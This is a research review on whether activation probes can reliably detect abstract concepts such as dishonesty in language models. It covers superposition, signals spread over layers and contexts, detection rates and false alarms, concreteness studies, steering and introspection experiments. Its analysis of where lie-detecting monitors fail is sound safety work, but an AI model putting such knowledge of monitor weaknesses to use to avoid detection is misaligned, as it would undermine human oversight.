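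When a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, no probe can be at right angles to all the other concepts, so some interference remains. Garg and colleagues prove that for linear probes to read every concept, the number of dimensions must grow roughly with the square of the number of concepts active at once, but only with the logarithm of the total number of concepts. Nonlinear methods can work with fewer dimensions, roughly in proportion to the number of active concepts.

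Random overlap probably doesn't harm a monitor much. The cosine of the angle between two directions measures their overlap, from 0 at right angles to 1 when they are the same. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/64 in size. If a different hundred concepts were active in every text, each as strongly as the monitored one, the interference would have a standard deviation of about 10/64, or 0.16 times the signal. With no other noise, d′ would be about 6.4, which is almost perfect separation.

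Overlap between related concepts worries me no less than it would any engineer who has to set an alarm threshold, because it is systematic.

*Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* argues that related concepts overlap in meaningful ways, and *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that interference can strengthen the signal when concepts tend to occur together. An overlapping direction for secrecy might help a probe detect lying, since liars are often secretive. But the same overlap would also raise the probe's score on harmless secrets, such as plans for a surprise party.

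### Neurons, layers, tokens and sparse features

Researchers may call a concept "distributed" because it is spread over neurons, layers, tokens, sparse autoencoder features or contexts. These kinds of spread affect a detector in very different ways.

A neuron here is one of the numbers in an activation. Some neurons respond almost only to one concept. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes single neurons in the Pythia models that detect French text. Detecting other concepts takes several neurons. The sum of three neurons separated one compound word almost perfectly from other word combinations, although each of the three also responded to unrelated phrases.

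A concept can also be spread over layers, so a probe on one layer misses part of the signal. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, trained logistic probes for hallucination on every layer of Llama-3.1-8B and combined them. On questions like those used in training, this raised accuracy only from 92.8% for the best single layer to 93.5%. The gain was larger when they applied the same directions to a broader set of hallucinations, where accuracy rose from 71.0% to 81.8%.

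Spreading over tokens matters because a lie may take up only a few words of a long answer. A monitor that checks every token is more likely to catch the lie, but also more likely to raise a false alarm. If each token had an independent 1% chance of triggering a false alarm, a harmless answer of 100 tokens would trigger at least one 63% of the time. The real figure would be lower because neighbouring tokens aren't independent. Reading only the last token can work well for short texts. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) found that it separated true from false answers, and positive from negative reviews, better than taking the maximum score over all tokens.

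When a concept is spread over many sparse autoencoder features, the autoencoder itself may be the cause. Shi and colleagues describe an artificial dataset with two real features, on which a randomly constructed set of 1,000 features scored better on the autoencoder's training objective than the best set of two. They also describe a feature for words beginning with S that did not activate on "short" because a feature specific to that word activated instead. A concept that looks scattered may still have one direction in the activations, and a linear probe reads the activations directly.

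### Fixed patterns and changing ones

In a toy activation with four neurons, each neuron varies independently around zero in honest text, with a standard deviation of 1. If dishonesty raises one neuron by 3, a probe that reads that neuron has a d′ of 3.

Now suppose dishonesty raises each of the four neurons by 1.5 instead. Each has a d′ of only 1.5, so anyone who checked them one at a time would think the signal was weak. But if a probe adds them up, the total shifts by 6. The noise partly cancels, leaving a standard deviation of 2, so d′ is 6/2 = 3, the same as before.

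The same holds for any number of neurons. Spreading a concept over neurons in a fixed pattern is like rotating the space, and a probe whose weights are rotated the same way gives each text the same score as before. With 4,096 neurons, each would shift by less than a twentieth of a standard deviation, but the right probe would still have a d′ of 3. The practical difficulty is that researchers have to estimate all those weights from a limited number of examples.

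A probe loses signal when a concept's pattern changes with context. Suppose dishonesty raises the first neuron by 3 in stories, the second in business emails, the third in code reviews and the fourth in medical advice. The concept is just as strong in each context, but if a probe adds up all four neurons, its output shifts by only 3 and includes the noise of all four, so d′ is 3/2 = 1.5. No other single set of weights does better in every context, because giving more weight to one neuron means giving relatively less to another.

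More generally, suppose that there are k contexts with equally strong signals, that every pair of context directions has a cosine of ρ, and that the noise is isotropic, meaning equally large in every direction. For a probe along the average of the k directions:

d′ (averaged probe) = d′ (within one context) × √((1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k)

The factor is the cosine of the angle between the average direction and any one context direction. For four directions at right angles to each other, it is √(1/4) = 0.5. As the number of contexts grows, the factor approaches √ρ. So if the contexts share part of their direction, as the brain imaging of moral judgments would suggest, an averaged probe keeps some of its signal however many contexts there are, and at least half of it when ρ is 0.25.

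It is harder to say how far real models behave like this. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (Karlekar, Shi and colleagues, 2026) splits a concept's direction into a part that all contexts share and a part specific to each. One test gave Gemma-2B harmful and harmless prompts, some plain and others disguised with role-play or hypotheticals. In the training data, 95% of harmful prompts were disguised and 95% of harmless ones were plain. An ordinary logistic probe was 94.5% accurate on new prompts with the same mixture, 70.8% when the styles were balanced, and 46.5% when the pattern was reversed. The shared part alone was 91.0%, 86.8% and 81.5% accurate.

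The ordinary probe had probably learned the prompts' style as well as the harm, so the experiment is good evidence that a pooled probe can miss a better direction, but weak evidence that the model represents harm differently in each style. Adding the style-specific part back lowered accuracy on the reversed set to 43.4%, which also suggests this part mostly captured style.

Steering experiments show more dependence on context. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) calculated which direction would most promote a concept in each of eight neutral contexts. The directions for the same concept were nearly at right angles in early layers, and their cosines stayed below 0.2 in later ones. But these cosines can't simply replace ρ in the formula, because the best direction for steering may not be the best for detection. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments on truthfulness, the best probe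 direction changed the model's answers only 21–64% as much as the difference-in-means vector did. Angles between probe directions are more relevant, and researchers have measured some for moral concepts.

### How many cases the detector misses

If the scores of positive and negative cases both follow a normal distribution with the same variance, d′ determines how well the detector works:

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

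detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate = Φ(d′ − 2.33)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. To get the AUROC formula, subtract the score of a random harmless case from the score of a random positive case. The difference has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, and AUROC is the chance that it is above zero. Keeping false positives at 1% requires a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the average harmless score. The detection rate is the share of positive cases that score above that threshold.

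The table applies these formulas to a concept with a d′ of 3 within each context. The best probes in Sadeghi and Becker's study did slightly worse, with AUROCs of 0.96–0.98, which correspond to a d′ of about 2.5–2.9. The last column assumes that one case in 1,000 is bad.

| Arrangement | d′ | AUROC | Bad cases caught | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direction in every context | 3 | 0.98 | 75% | 7% |
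| Four directions with cosine 0.25, one averaged probe | 1.98 | 0.92 | 37% | 3.5% |
| Four directions at right angles, one averaged probe | 1.5 | 0.86 | 20% | 2% |
| Four directions at right angles, four separate probes | 3 each | 0.98 each | 58% | 5.5% |

Despite its AUROC of 0.86, this detector misses four in five bad cases at a 1% false-positive rate. Separate probes recover much of the loss, but not all of it, because together they must stay within that 1%. Each can therefore flag only about 0.25% of harmless cases and needs a higher threshold.

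Using separate probes also requires knowing the contexts in advance. If the direction for dishonesty in a fifth context is at right angles to the other four, none of the probes will detect dishonesty there better than chance. If all five directions have a cosine of 0.25 with one another, the probe averaged over the first four has a d′ of about 1.1 in the fifth context and catches 12% of bad cases.

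Even the best arrangement in the table produces mostly false alarms. Out of 100,000 cases, 100 are bad and the detector catches 75 of them, but it also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 75 of the 1,074 flags (about 7%) are correct. Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.1% would make about 32% of flags correct, but the detector would then catch only 46% of bad cases. Many false alarms could be acceptable if a flag only triggers a second, more expensive check, but not if it automatically blocks the user.

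### Where the assumptions fail

Noise in real activations is stronger in some directions than in others. Sadeghi and Becker compared two kinds of direction for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. The difference-in-means vector had AUROCs of 0.60–0.89, while a direction that also accounted for how activations vary within each class reached 0.96–0.98 on the same data. If the noise had been isotropic, the two directions would have been the same. A low score from a difference-in-means vector can therefore result from noise that a better probe would avoid. The loss from averaging could also be larger or smaller than the formula predicts, depending on how close the average direction lies to the noisy ones.

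The variances of the harmless and bad scores needn't be equal either. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) allows for this by dividing the distance between the means by the square root of the average of the two variances. With d′ defined this way, the AUROC formula still holds for normal scores, but the detection formula doesn't. If d′ is 3 and the standard deviation is 1.2 for harmless cases and 0.75 for bad ones, the detector catches 61% of bad cases at a 1% false-positive rate. Swapping the two standard deviations raises this to 85% without changing the AUROC. In practice, the harmless scores seem more likely to have the larger spread, since harmless text covers nearly everything people write about.

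Contexts can also shift the scores of harmless cases. Karlekar and colleagues point out that a direction fitted to pooled data partly captures the difference between contexts. Medical advice might then score higher than business emails whether or not it is honest, and a single threshold would raise too many false alarms in one context and miss too much in the other.

The assumption that scores are normally distributed is most doubtful for the highest-scoring harmless texts, which is where the threshold lies. Suppose 2% of harmless texts are stories about liars, and the probe scores them just like real dishonesty. If d′ between the other harmless texts and real dishonesty is 3, the stories lower AUROC only from 0.98 to 0.97. But keeping the false positive rate at 1% now requires a threshold high enough to exclude more than half of the stories, and the probe then catches about 45% of real cases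 instead of 75%.

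## Comparing abstract and concrete words inside models

Most studies that compare abstract and concrete words test only whether a word's concreteness shows up in a model's activations, which is easier than using matched probes to compare how well each kind of concept can be detected. The results don't show how well a model represents abstract concepts, because it could register very clearly that "justice" is an abstract word and still represent justice itself either well or badly.

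Suppose activations have only two numbers, with "table" at (3, 2), "hammer" at (3, −2), "justice" at (−3, 2) and "duty" at (−3, −2). The first number separates concrete words from abstract ones, and the second separates "justice" from "duty" as well as it separates "table" from "hammer". If "justice" were instead at (−3, 0.2) and "duty" at (−3, −0.2), a concreteness probe would still work perfectly because it uses only the first number. But "justice" and "duty" would be ten times closer together than "table" and "hammer", so a little noise would mix them up. Only this second arrangement would be a problem for a monitor, and finding a concreteness direction doesn't show which arrangement a model has.

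### Where people and models place the same words

Iaia, Choksi and colleagues (2025), in *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models*, compared how people and models arrange 40 German nouns by similarity. Forty people looked at three nouns at a time, such as the German words for body, face and figure, and picked the one least like the other two. Together they judged all 9,880 possible triplets. Each pair of nouns appears in 38 triplets, and the pair's similarity is the share of those triplets in which people picked the third noun. Concreteness played no part in this task, and the same people rated the nouns for it only afterwards.

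Representational similarity analysis compares such an arrangement with a model's by using the distances between words. Researchers can't compare the two point by point, because the human judgments come without coordinates and every model has its own axes. Forty nouns make 780 pairs. Each pair has one distance according to people and another according to the model, which here is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two words' vectors. Researchers then correlate the two lists of distances by rank. The correlation is 1 if the model orders the pairs from closest to furthest apart the same way people do, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

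The correlation was 0.53 for word2vec and 0.51 for fastText, two older systems that give each word a single fixed vector. It was 0.37 and 0.24 for two versions of the language model BERT, and only 0.14 for GPT-2. People's judgments of similarity also correlated with similarity in concreteness, at 0.53, so they tended to find two nouns alike if they later rated them as about equally concrete. The models showed the same tendency more weakly, at 0.17 to 0.30, except for GPT-2, where it was not significant.

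Iaia and colleagues then removed concreteness from the model vectors to see how much of the match depended on it. They fitted a regression that predicts a word's vector from its concreteness rating, subtracted the prediction, and repeated the comparison with what was left. The match with people fell by 20.6% on average. It fell most for word2vec, from 0.53 to about 0.39. Removing word frequency, word length or similarity of spelling never lowered the match by as much as 8%.

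A fifth is a lot for one property, but it leaves about four-fifths of the match unexplained. The choice of nouns also favoured concreteness. Iaia and colleagues sorted a larger pool of nouns into groups of related words, took the group that varied most in concreteness, and picked eight very concrete and eight very abstract nouns from it. Concreteness might play a smaller role in a random sample of nouns. Across the 40 nouns, concreteness and imageability correlated at 0.93, so the experiment provides little evidence about which of the two the models pick up.

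The bigger limitation for monitoring is that, even for BERT and GPT-2, Iaia and colleagues used the vector that the model looks up for a word before any layer has processed it. A monitor would read later layers, where Abdelwahab and colleagues' detectors worked far better.

### Reading concreteness from activations

In *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens*, Ghosh and Jiang (2026) examined every layer of four models with 8 to 20 billion parameters. They gave each model a noun, asked how concrete it was on a scale from 1 to 5, and recorded the activation at the last token of the question. They then trained a small neural network to predict Brysbaert and colleagues' human ratings from that activation. For nouns on their own, the predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.98 in all four models. When the question included a Wikipedia sentence containing the noun, the correlation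 was between 0.82 and 0.92. The activations held more information about concreteness than the models' written answers, which correlated with the human ratings at only 0.63–0.70 without a sentence and 0.58–0.66 with one.

The correlation is probably lower with a sentence because people rated the words in isolation, while a sentence can use a word figuratively, as in "window of opportunity". With a sentence, the correlation peaked in the early layers and then declined, as expected if a model starts from a word's usual meaning and adjusts it to the context. Ghosh and Jiang tested this with 500 pairs of sentences that use the same noun literally and figuratively, such as a rusty chain on a gate and a chain of events that ruins a company. In Llama-3.1-8B, the predicted concreteness was higher for the literal sentences from the second layer onwards.

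They also looked for a single direction by computing a difference-in-means vector at each layer between nouns rated 4 or higher and nouns rated 2 or lower, then extracting the direction these vectors had most in common across layers. From the middle layers on, this direction separated literal from figurative uses with an AUROC of about 0.90. In Llama, it also scored 0.93–0.96 on four existing collections of idioms and metaphors that were not used to find it, compared with 0.95–0.99 for classifiers trained on each collection with all 4,096 numbers. It did worse on metonymy, where a noun stands for something closely related to it, as in "the church joined the movement". On one collection of those sentences it scored only 0.60, but the trained classifier scored only 0.63.

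Concreteness therefore does well on strength and transfer, and apparently on concentration. It is itself an abstract concept, since nobody can see or touch the concreteness of a word, so it is a counterexample to any claim that models can't represent abstract concepts cleanly. But it is a favorable case, with three advantages that honesty lacks. Thousands of words have a concreteness rating, people agree about the extremes, and concreteness affects which other words appear nearby in almost any text.

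Some of these results are also weaker than they look. Ghosh and Jiang's question asked directly about concreteness, which encourages the model to compute it at the token they read, whereas a monitor has to work when the text doesn't ask about concreteness. The tests on idioms and metaphors are better in this respect, because they read the activation at the noun itself. The predictor was a neural network with three hidden layers, so the 0.98 doesn't show that a linear probe would do as well. The 25,000 Wikipedia sentences also contain only 15,853 different nouns. Unless all the examples of each noun were kept together in either the training or the test data, the network was tested on some nouns it had been trained on. When the prompt leaves out the sentence, the question about a repeated noun is identical each time.

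The evidence for a single direction also has a weakness. Ghosh and Jiang found that the AUROC fell when they used two, three or four directions instead of one, and they conclude that concreteness lies mainly along one. But they averaged the scores from the separate directions, and averaging a strong signal with a weaker one can lower the AUROC even if the weaker one adds information. A classifier that learned how to weight each direction would be a fairer test.

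### Ratings and free associations

Ghosh and Jiang found a difference between models' activations and their written ratings, which shows that a model can contain information it doesn't fully use. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, found a much larger difference of this sort for abstract words. They repeated two psychology experiments in which people had listed whatever a word brought to mind. In the first, 21 models each listed four properties for 293 abstract nouns. The example in the instructions was "sympathy", with the properties "hug", "friends", "joy" and "sun". Another model then sorted the properties into four categories: things people sense or do (hug), social situations (friends), internal states (joy) and verbal associations (sun).

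For each of four categories, Chlapanis and colleagues correlated how often people used the category for each noun with how often a model did, then averaged the four correlations. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached 0.38, while two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. In the second experiment, which used 235 abstract words and different categories, the best model reached 0.37 against a human ceiling of 0.92. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

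Part of the difference lies in the properties that models list. Internal states make up 32.5% of the properties people give, compared with 13.5% for GPT-5.4. Verbal associations make up 26% for people and 45% for GPT-5.4. This fits Kousta and colleagues' view that feelings help people understand abstract words, and it suggests that models draw on feelings less, at least when listing properties.

Most of the gap between people and models on abstract words reflects a general difference in how they list properties. Chlapanis and colleagues also ran their second experiment with 119 concrete words as a control. Every model matched people better on these, with an average correlation of 0.44 compared with 0.26 for the abstract words. The human ceiling was 0.92 in both cases, so the models fell 0.48 short on concrete words and 0.66 short on abstract ones. Chlapanis and colleagues argue that the gap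 is specific to abstract concepts, but these results support the weaker conclusion that it is larger for abstract words.

The models did much better in a third experiment, in which Chlapanis and colleagues asked them to rate how strongly each of 751 nouns relates to 14 dimensions, including colour, emotion, morality and time. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.76, against a ceiling of about 0.87. Chlapanis and colleagues also compared this task with the first listing task, using only the 93 nouns and three categories that the two share. On these, the average model reached 78% of the human ceiling when rating and 32% when listing.

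So the models have much of the relevant information about abstract words but don't use it as people do when they list properties freely. The models' activations also suggest this. Chlapanis and colleagues searched two Gemma 3 models for sparse autoencoder features that follow the human ratings, and for most dimensions the best feature correlated with the ratings at between 0.6 and 0.8. Picking the best of many candidates inflates the correlations a little, but with 751 nouns, chance alone wouldn't produce anything close to 0.6. In the smaller model, a feature for edible foods correlated at 0.58 with people's ratings of sensory content, although the model's own ratings had almost no correlation with theirs (−0.09). However, the features weren't pure, and one of those for time responded mostly to advantages and setbacks.

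A monitor reads activations, so a model's odd lists alone don't give us reason to expect the monitor to fail, but they do call for care in interpreting its successes. Even if a probe finds that "betrayal" activates something like moral disapproval, the model may not use that representation when it produces its next sentence.

The ratings also give some indication of how models handle value concepts, because Chlapanis and colleagues grouped morality with emotion, thought and how positive or negative a word is in one "internal" component. All 21 models did fairly well on this component, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.79. Correlations for sensory content varied far more, from −0.16 to 0.89, and only the larger models did well. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.74 on internal content and −0.16 on sensory content. We should expect the opposite if models trained largely on text had special trouble with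 things people can't see or touch. The biggest models rate sensory content at least as well as internal content, so any advantage for internal content is limited to smaller models.

It is unclear how much of the listing gap comes from learning from text and how much from the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B scored 0.45 without that later training and 0.36 with it, using the same prompt format. That experiment also compares English lists from models with German lists from people, and its ceiling doesn't account for translation. The second experiment was in English from the start and found about the same gap, so translation can't be the main explanation.

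### Comparisons with brain activity

Brain scans provide a standard that doesn't depend on what a model writes. Kolling and Toneva (2026), in *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations*, used fMRI recordings of seven people who listened to autobiographical stories. They described the words in the stories by their activations at layer 15 of LLaMA2-7B, an older open model from Meta, and separately by scores for 65 properties, such as colour, taste, fear and benefit. Four language models had assigned these scores to each content word in its context. Kolling and Toneva trained regressions on nine stories to predict brain activity from each description, and tested them on another story.

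They then worked out how much of the predictable brain activity the two descriptions have in common:

shared = explained by activations + explained by property scores − explained by both together

Across the whole brain, the activations explained 3.9% of the variation in the recordings, the property scores explained 2.8%, and both together explained 3.9%. The shared part is therefore 3.9 + 2.8 − 3.9 = 2.8%, so the activations explained nearly all the variation that the property scores did.

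Kolling and Toneva repeated the calculation with only the ten most concrete properties, such as face, music and taste, and again with only the ten most abstract, such as cognition, fearful and benefit. The concrete properties had more in common with the activations than the abstract ones did, both across the whole brain and in three of the four language regions. At least six of the seven participants showed this difference in each of these areas, but only four did in the fourth region.

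This has a simpler explanation than LLaMA2-7B representing abstract meaning less well. Talk of faces and music may just leave a clearer trace in a brain scan than talk of benefits, and the shared part can't be larger than what the properties predict. If the model were missing abstract meaning, the abstract scores should predict brain activity that the activations don't. Kolling and Toneva expected to find this but didn't, in any region. With seven participants, they could have missed a small effect, since all the property scores together added only 0.07% to what the activations explained.

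*Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026) also gives little support to a general deficit for abstract words. It examined small volumes of the brain that respond more to sentences with abstract meanings and others that respond more to concrete ones. For both kinds, adding information from a language model's activations predicted brain responses substantially better than how surprising each word was could alone.

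### Model width and overlapping features

Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025), in *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, argue that a model needs a large activation space to represent abstract concepts linearly. They trained linear probes to tell pleasant situations, such as a message from a crush, from unpleasant ones, such as a friend who fails to turn up. The probes were clearly more accurate in models with more than 2,000 numbers in each activation. But they tested no concrete concepts in this experiment, so a probe for dogs might have improved in the same way. Wider models also tend to be larger and better trained, so it is hard to tell whether width caused the improvement. A study that treats both kinds of concept alike would give better evidence of a difference. *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) does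 this with steering and reports that abstract concepts are spread over more layers.

In exploratory experiments, an independent researcher compared prompts about abstract and concrete topics in Gemma 3 270M, a very small model from Google. The researcher wrote ten prompts about abstract topics, such as censorship and inequality, and ten about concrete ones, such as limestone and blood, and recorded which sparse autoencoder features were active at layer 15. Of the features active for either group, only 10.2% were active for both. The overlap was nearly 30% between prompts about positive and negative topics, and between prompts about living and non-living things.

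Part of the difference came from the wording of the prompts. The abstract prompts mentioned a debate and the concrete ones mentioned components, so some features may have responded to the template instead of the topic. In a follow-up, the researcher put the same words into neutral phrases such as "Tell me about limestone", and the overlap rose to between 17% and 24%. In sentences from Wikipedia, it was 32.5%. The two groups still differed, but much less than they had with the original prompts.

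The follow-up also tested whether features were stable across five ways of phrasing the prompts. In at least four of the five, 57 features favoured the concrete words and only 18 favoured the abstract words. This is what we should see if a model represents abstract concepts in ways that vary with context, as the research on semantic diversity in people suggests. But the concrete topics also have more in common than the abstract ones. Limestone, granite and volcanoes all belong to geology, so a single feature for rocks would favour the concrete group under any phrasing. The researcher estimated that about 30% of the stable concrete features had nothing to do with concreteness, including one that responded to the letter "m". Sparse autoencoders can also split a concept that has one direction in the activations into several features, so a linear probe could still detect an abstract concept that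 has few stable features. Ten words of each kind are too few to tell whether the difference comes from abstractness or from the particular words.

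## Changing activations: do abstract concepts respond differently?

If models represent abstract concepts more weakly than concrete ones, adding an abstract concept's direction to the activations should change the output less. A large experiment with models that describe images found this smaller effect. Experiments with text have produced conflicting results, partly because researchers define "abstract" differently.

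### Steering models that describe images

*Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models* covers six image-and-text models from the Qwen, Gemma and LLaVA families. The researchers steered them towards entities (cat, apple), visual styles (cartoon, Picasso), emotions (disgust, sadness) and abstract concepts (justice, danger). For each concept, they computed a difference-in-means vector at every layer from 100 pairs of images, with the concept present in only one image of each pair. They then showed the model an image, added the vector at one layer, and asked for a description. For example, when the image showed bowls of fruit and the vector was for "fish", the description mentioned a glass that appeared to contain a fish.

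They measured the effect in three ways. The success rate is the share of descriptions in which OpenAI's GPT-4o found the target concept. Similarity is how close the description is in meaning to the concept, as measured with a separate language model. The boost is the factor by which steering multiplies the target word's weight in the choice of the next word.

For each measure, they also calculated how evenly the effect is spread over the layers, as one minus the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. This index is 1 if steering works equally well at every layer and close to 0 if it works at only one layer out of many. The table gives averages over the six models.

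| Kind of concept | Success at best layer | Spread of success | Similarity at best layer | Spread of similarity | Spread of boost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entities | 0.587 | 0.071 | 0.408 | 0.024 | 0.932 |
| Visual styles | 0.257 | 0.338 | 0.485 | 0.053 | 0.965 |
| Emotions | 0.754 | 0.341 | 0.585 | 0.052 | 0.899 |
| Abstract concepts | 0.253 | 0.429 | 0.329 | 0.038 | 0.942 |

Steering towards abstract concepts succeeded less than half as often as steering towards entities, and the successes spanned many more layers. The paper concludes that models represent entities in a few specific layers and abstract concepts across the whole network.

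There is little evidence for the second half of that conclusion. Only the success rate shows a large difference between kinds of concept in how widely they are spread across layers. Every kind looks concentrated in very few layers when judged by similarity, but spread over nearly all of them when judged by the boost, so the index depends heavily on what the researchers measured.

The index also rises when an effect is weak, so a weak effect at one layer can look more spread out than a strong effect at one layer. Suppose a model has ten layers, and GPT-4o would count 5% of descriptions as successes regardless of steering. If steering towards "cat" works at only one layer and raises success there to 60%, the index is 0.53. If steering towards "justice" also works at only one layer but raises success there to just 25%, the index is 0.74. The results for visual styles fit this pattern. The three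 models with the lowest peak success have spreads of 0.44 to 0.52, compared with 0.16 to 0.25 for the three with the highest.

Steering probably didn't cause all the successes, because GPT-4o could count a description that would have mentioned the concept anyway. For abstract concepts, the researchers asked the model to describe the image's "deep meaning", a prompt likely to produce words like "hope" and "peace". In Gemma3-4B, steering towards abstract concepts cut the target word's weight to about a ten-thousandth even at the best layer, yet GPT-4o counted 30% of the descriptions as successes.

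The lower peak for abstract concepts is harder to dismiss, but the results don't divide by whether people can perceive a concept. Emotions did best of all, though nobody can see sadness itself. Visual styles such as cartoons, which anyone can see, did as badly as abstract concepts.

The image pairs differed too. For entities, the researchers paired each photograph with a copy that had an object edited out, so the two images were otherwise nearly identical. For abstract concepts, they compared stock photographs tagged with a word to photographs tagged with its opposite. The vector for "peace" came from comparing doves and handshakes with battlefields, so it may partly represent incidental features of those scenes, such as sky and smoke. Poor matching can't be the whole explanation, because steering towards visual styles also failed most of the time, even though those pairs showed the same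 scene in two styles.

Another result in the paper suggests that the vectors weren't the main problem. They raised the target word's score 88–98% as much as a real image of the concept did for entities, and 78–88% as much for abstract concepts. That difference is small compared with the gap in success. A photograph of a courtroom may not make a model much more likely to output "justice", in which case a vector that imitates the photograph won't either.

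The paper also reports that the spread for abstract concepts grows with model size, from 0.30 to 0.41 in Qwen3-VL and from 0.31 to 0.41 in Gemma 3. It suggests that complex concepts need the extra layers. But in the Gemma models, the layers where steering towards abstract concepts worked best cluster near the end of the network, which fits poorly with the idea that these concepts are stored throughout it. Even if the spread is real, it needn't make monitoring harder, because a concept present at many layers gives engineers more places to read it.

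### Steering the form and content of a response

The ranking was the opposite in text models. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) steered three small language models towards 150 properties of a response, which they divided equally into low-, mid- and high-level. Low-level properties included containing emojis or bold type, mid-level ones included asking a clarifying question or giving a warning, and high-level ones included adopting the persona of a caring peer or mentioning machine learning. They counted a response as a success only if it had the property and still answered the prompt coherently. They left out every combination of prompt and property for which the model succeeded without steering, which removes the background successes that obscure the image experiment's results.

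With difference-in-means vectors, steering Qwen3-1.7B succeeded 10.3% of the time for low-level properties, 24.1% for mid-level ones and 23.1% for high-level ones. In all three models, with either these vectors or vectors from linear probes, steering succeeded 1.8 to 2.2 times as often for high-level properties as for low-level ones, and slightly more often for mid-level properties than for high-level ones.

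These rates look low because they average over every steering strength, including strengths too weak to have any effect and strengths that turn the response into nonsense. So they partly measure how wide the range of workable strengths is. A property that can be steered every time at one strength but never at the others would get a low score. The image experiment used one strength and reported the best layer, so its percentages aren't comparable with these.

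Fan and colleagues suggest that steering vectors capture surface features less well than richer concepts. I think timing is what makes surface features awkward for this method.

The method adds the same vector at every token, but an emoji belongs at only a few of them. A vector strong enough to produce one emoji can easily make the model produce emojis without stopping. Adding a constant vector suits a persona or a topic better, because either can affect every sentence.

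### Asking the model what changed

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) tested whether Claude models could report a concept injected into their activations. Lindsey told the models that a researcher might inject "thoughts", then added the vector for a word and asked whether they detected an injected thought and what it was about. A trial succeeded only if the model reported the injection before using the word, and then identified the word. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength, and gave no false reports in 100 trials without an injection.

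Lindsey also compared famous people, countries, verbs, concrete nouns and abstract nouns, with 50 words of each kind. Opus 4.1 did best on the abstract nouns, many of which are value concepts or close to them, including duty, evil, justice, equality, loyalty, betrayal and truth. This is some evidence against the view that models represent value concepts only faintly.

The lead could still be partly an artefact. If Lindsey tried each word once, a success rate of 20% would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so a small lead could be chance. Lindsey's method of building the vectors may also favour abstract words. Each vector is the activation after a prompt such as "Tell me about justice", minus the average for 100 other words, most of which name physical things such as desks, jackets and glaciers. Subtracting that average removes much of what physical things have in common from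 the vector for "hats", but leaves whatever sets abstract words apart from physical things in the vector for "justice". The vectors for abstract words might then be longer, which would make the injections stronger.

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found the opposite tendency in Gemma3-27B. They injected vectors for 500 words, 100 times each. The model reported an injection in 38% of trials on average, but the rate was at least 90% for 55 words and zero for 63. The words with high rates tended to be concrete and distinctive, such as garlic, thunderstorms and scorpions. Those with a rate of zero included irony, karma and skepticism, but also pillows, silk and mirrors. Vector length doesn't explain the differences, since longer vectors led to slightly fewer reports.

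Macar and colleagues also computed the direction that separates the vectors the model often reported from those it rarely reported. Prompts about concrete objects lie towards the often-reported end and prompts about abstract concepts towards the other. However, prompts about science and computer code, much of whose content is abstract, also lie towards the often-reported end. Macar and colleagues interpret the direction as a contrast between factual, confident text and uncertain text, which fits these results better than a contrast between concrete and abstract does.

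The two studies don't contradict each other outright. They used different models, and Lindsey required the model to name the right word, while the Gemma results compare words only by whether the model reported an injection. Macar and colleagues found that reporting an injection and naming the injected concept depend on largely separate mechanisms in different layers.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found a similar split when they injected 821 nouns into two much larger open models. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 54% of coherent responses, but it named the right word in at most 14% at any layer. Three-quarters of its 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple". The rest had an average concreteness rating of 4.06, compared with 3.70 for the injected words. The wrong guesses of Llama 3.1 405B also tended to be concrete words.

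This drift mostly shows what a model guesses when it has little information. Lederman and Mahowald found no sign that wrong guesses were related in meaning to the injected word, so the drift isn't evidence that the models confused abstract concepts with concrete ones. If anything, a habit of guessing concrete words should help a model name injected concrete words by luck, so it can't explain why Opus 4.1 did best on abstract nouns.

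### Why a self-report differs from a probe

A probe reads the activations directly, whereas a self-report depends on later layers. Those layers must respond to the injected vector, override the model's usual answer and produce the right word. If one of these steps fails, the output doesn't show which one.

Whether a model reports an injected concept depends heavily on its default answer. Macar and colleagues traced part of this process in Gemma to features that promote the answer "no" unless an injection suppresses them. When they removed the direction associated with refusing requests, reports of injections rose from 11% to 64% at the same injection strength, while false reports rose from zero to 7%. Training a model to deny having thoughts can therefore stop it from reporting a concept that is plainly present.

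When researchers injected "irony" into Gemma's activations, Gemma denied detecting any injected thought, then said the question made it feel like a character in a philosophical joke. A probe along the injected direction, at the layer of the injection, would have easily detected irony, because the researchers had added that direction there.

Self-reports can also err in the other direction, because an injection can make a model agree to things that aren't true. Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen whether it detected a feeling of having hands, using one of the settings where it was best at reporting injections. With a vector injected, it said yes 29% of the time, which was still less often than it reported injections.

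These vectors are also an incomplete test of what monitoring requires. They come from prompts that ask the model to talk about a word, so they mainly capture mentions of a concept rather than its application to a situation.

### What "abstract" means in these experiments

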